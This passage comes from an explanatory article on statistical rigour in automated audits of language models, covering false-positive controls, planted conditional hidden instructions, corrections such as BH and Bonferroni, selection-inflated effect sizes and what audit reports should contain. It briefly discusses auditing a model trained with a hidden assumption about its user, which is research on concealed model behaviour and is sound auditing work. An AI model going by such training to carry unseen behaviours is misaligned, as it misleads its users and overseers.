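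The agent has tools for sending prompts and ending the conversation, but none for calculating a p-value, so its 5% level is an impression formed from reading the answers. Even if it could calculate an ordinary p-value, the result would be invalid because the agent uses earlier answers to choose its next prompts and to decide when to stop.

The researchers measured the false positive rate by running the agent on two identical models, where every finding is false. They describe the rate as low, though not zero. This control tests the whole procedure at once, so unlike a calculated p-value, it needs no assumptions about independence, stopping or how the agent picks its hypotheses.

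In the control, the agent rarely reported a difference between identical models, but it reported one in nearly every run when the models differed. If chance alone produced the findings, the two rates would be similar, so most of the nearly 50 findings per pair of different models must reflect some real difference.

But 50 runs can't measure a low rate precisely. Even if none of the 50 had produced a false finding, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 5% per run, the chance of at least one false finding in 50 runs would be 92%.

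Comparing identical models also can't reveal when an agent notices a real difference but describes it wrongly. A second control addresses this by giving one model a hidden instruction that applies only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. A language model checks each prompt and adds the instruction only when the condition is met, so the two models are otherwise the same.

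The agent was much better at identifying the behavior than the condition. In one case, the planted change was different Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indents Python with four spaces and the other with two, but left out the condition about animals. It had seen a real difference, but its finding is wrong for nearly all Python requests. In another case, the only planted change was British spelling in response to prompts with spelling errors. The agent reported that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, which is either a false finding or a side effect of the hidden instructions.

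This second control is closer to a real audit because true and false findings can occur together. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the hidden instruction may change other things about an answer. They expect that having separate agents write and validate hypotheses would substantially reduce false positives.

For each pair of models, Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked the three most interesting findings for publication. If 5% of the findings are false and the choice is random, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the three is false. If false findings are three times as likely to be picked because they are more surprising, the chance rises to about 35%. Neither control covers this step, since the researchers ran both on the agent alone. They could extend the controls to it by planting known false findings in the list and recording how often Gemini picks one.

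### Partial correction and declared families

Abeliuk and colleagues apply BH only to words, but they also compare high-status and low-status names on about 12 other measures, such as sentence complexity and sentiment, for each of nine topics and three models. About 16 of these 324 tests would be significant at the 5% level if names had no effect.

The article focuses on employment advice because the effects were largest there. With GPT-4o mini, users with high-status names received answers that were 0.48 standard deviations more positive. This difference is about 4.5 standard errors, enough to pass Bonferroni's correction for all 324 tests if the answers are independent. The article highlights four other significant differences for this topic and model, including more hedging toward low-status names, but none of them would pass.

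The answers are probably not independent, because all 60 high-status profiles use the first name Agustina or Agustín and all 58 low-status ones use Nayareth or Byron. A model's reaction to one of those four names therefore affects dozens of answers. The direction also reversed with Qwen 2.5, which was more positive toward low-status names, while Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in sentiment. The researchers are right to call patterns across topics descriptive, but a reader who looks only at the significance stars could easily miss this.

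Gullstrand Heander and colleagues declared their families of hypotheses in advance. They had five AI agents review and fix 465 code changes, and repeated this with three language models. They preregistered the analysis while the reviews were running, before anyone had read the results. Their main hypothesis was that agents use fewer tokens on better-structured code. They would count it as supported only if the relationship was negative for all three models and at least two of the three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

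They applied no correction to this rule, and it doesn't need one. Each interval has at most a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below zero by luck, so the chance that at least two do is below 4%, regardless of how the three results depend on each other. Picking the best of several results would make a false finding more likely, but this rule requires results to agree, which has the opposite effect.

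The researchers also registered three specific code problems, such as duplicated code, and applied Holm's rule to those three tests. They labeled everything else exploratory and applied BH to it as one family, so readers know which threshold each finding had to pass.

In a first pilot with 21 code changes, the correlation between code quality and review cost was −0.68 (p < 0.001), but it disappeared in the second pilot. The well-structured code in the first pilot had come in small changes, which cost less to review regardless of quality. Correcting for multiple tests would not have caught this confound.

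In the main study, each extra point on a ten-point quality scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The researchers also report that when they exclude changes on which a reviewing agent got stuck, one of the three relationships shrinks by about half and its interval includes zero. The main hypothesis would still meet its criterion, but readers can see which result is fragile.

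### When an audit can do without correction

Some researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons because their aims are exploratory. Tjuatja and Neubig call their system a tool for generating hypotheses, and Google DeepMind calls its agent a proof of concept. This is a good reason if somebody tests the findings before acting on them, but not if a finding appears in a headline or a safety report as a fact about the model.

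Large effects are another good reason, provided that a reader can check their size against the number of candidates. The 20 largest differences from Jiang and colleagues pass this check, but a difference that looks large in a small sample can fail it. If model A shows a behavior in all five of its answers to a prompt and model B shows it in none, the one-sided p-value is 0.004, and an agent that compares 250 features will see a split like that about once by chance. A large effect can also have a different cause from the one in the hypothesis, as the first pilot of the code review study shows.

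Replication can replace correction for multiple testing if researchers retest every finding on fresh outputs, keep each finding's wording fixed and report the failures. Spot checks provide much weaker evidence. If an auditor checks five of 50 findings at random and confirms all five, the upper 95% confidence limit on the number of false findings is still 21. Google DeepMind reports that its findings hold up to spot checks, but not how many checks it made.

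Agreement between separate studies is better evidence. Bartosz Cywiński, one of Kempf's co-authors, and colleagues had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both examined this model, using different prompts and methods, and both found that its answers were shorter and less detailed than the original model's. Chance seems unlikely to have produced the same finding twice. Both also missed the trained-in assumption. Kempf and colleagues attributed their miss to their prompts, only 57 of which were well suited to revealing it.

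### Why reported effects are too large

Correction limits false findings, but it doesn't stop selection from exaggerating the effects of true ones, as happened in the table-lookup audit described earlier.

Suppose again that model B hedges on 40% of medical questions and model A on 30%, and that the auditor has 280 answers from each. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points. If the auditor repeated the test many times and reported only the results that passed, the average reported difference would exceed the true 10 points.

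| Procedure, from the batch of 200 | Smallest difference that passes | Average reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.6 points | 11.4 points |
| BH, *q* = 10% | 10.3 points | 13.4 points |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 14.0 points | 16.1 points |

A stricter correction makes the exaggeration worse. With Bonferroni's correction, B can't be reported unless its measured difference is at least 4 points too high. More data reduces the problem, because a real behavior then passes without its difference being overestimated.

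Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable. A 95% interval here extends 7.9 points each way. If the true difference is 5 points, a result that passes Bonferroni's threshold is at least 9 points too high, so its interval cannot contain the true value. In the batch of 200 with BH at 10%, about 14% of the intervals for reported findings miss the true difference, instead of 5%. Most of those misses come from false findings, whose intervals always exclude the true value of zero.

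In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed intervals that allow for this. They defined the *false coverage rate* as the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counting it as zero when there are no findings. If an auditor tests *m* hypotheses and reports *R* of them, each interval should have a confidence level of

1 − *R* × *q*/*m*,

where *q* is now the limit on the false coverage rate. With 10 findings out of 200 and a 5% limit, the level is 1 − 10 × 0.05/200, or 99.75%. The interval then extends 3.02 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which is about 12.1 points. A measured difference of 13.4 points gets an interval from 1.3 to 25.5. In the example, the share of intervals that miss falls from 14% to about 2%. The basic guarantee requires independent estimates and a standard selection rule such as BH.

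These intervals are wide and still centered on the exaggerated estimate. A finding that barely passed BH at 10.3 points would get an interval from −1.8 to 22.4, which includes zero because the 5% coverage limit is stricter than the 10% limit used for testing. An auditor who can still query the models would do better to measure each finding again on 280 fresh answers per model and publish only the new estimate. As long as the auditor publishes it regardless of the result, that estimate is correct on average and its ordinary 95% interval has the stated coverage.

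For the full list of hypotheses, the held-out accuracies from Kempf and colleagues are not inflated by selection, because the held-out answers played no part in choosing the hypotheses. Looking only at the most accurate ones reintroduces selection bias. Jiang and colleagues measured frequency differences on the same answers they used to pick the features, so the differences are probably somewhat too large, although luck can account for only a few points of a 46-point difference.

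### What a report has to contain

A reader can redo the correction for Tjuatja and Neubig's eight strings in a minute. For most of the other studies, something is missing. Kempf and colleagues give the necessary numbers for 18 examples but not for the remaining hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues list the valid hypotheses with their differences, but not the ones that failed or the underlying rates. Abeliuk and colleagues mark most results with stars, and "p < 0.001" isn't precise enough when the threshold is 0.00015. To let others recompute the correction, a report needs:

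- Every hypothesis tested, including the failures, in the exact words that the judge received.
- An exact p-value or e-value for each one, and its effect size with a standard error.
- Every filter between the proposer and the test, with the data it used and the number of hypotheses it removed.
- The split between the data that the proposer saw and the data used for testing, with the number of distinct prompts and of answers per prompt.
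- The family, the error rate and its limit, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing results.
- The rule for when to stop collecting answers and writing hypotheses, and any earlier runs, proposer instructions or judge prompts that the researchers discarded.

Reporting a full batch of 200 hypotheses takes a spreadsheet with 200 rows and about a page of text. The software already has nearly all of this information when the audit ends, but someone has to record the discarded runs as they happen. With the full list, a lender interested in one model and a journalist searching through all the models can each apply the correction that fits their question.
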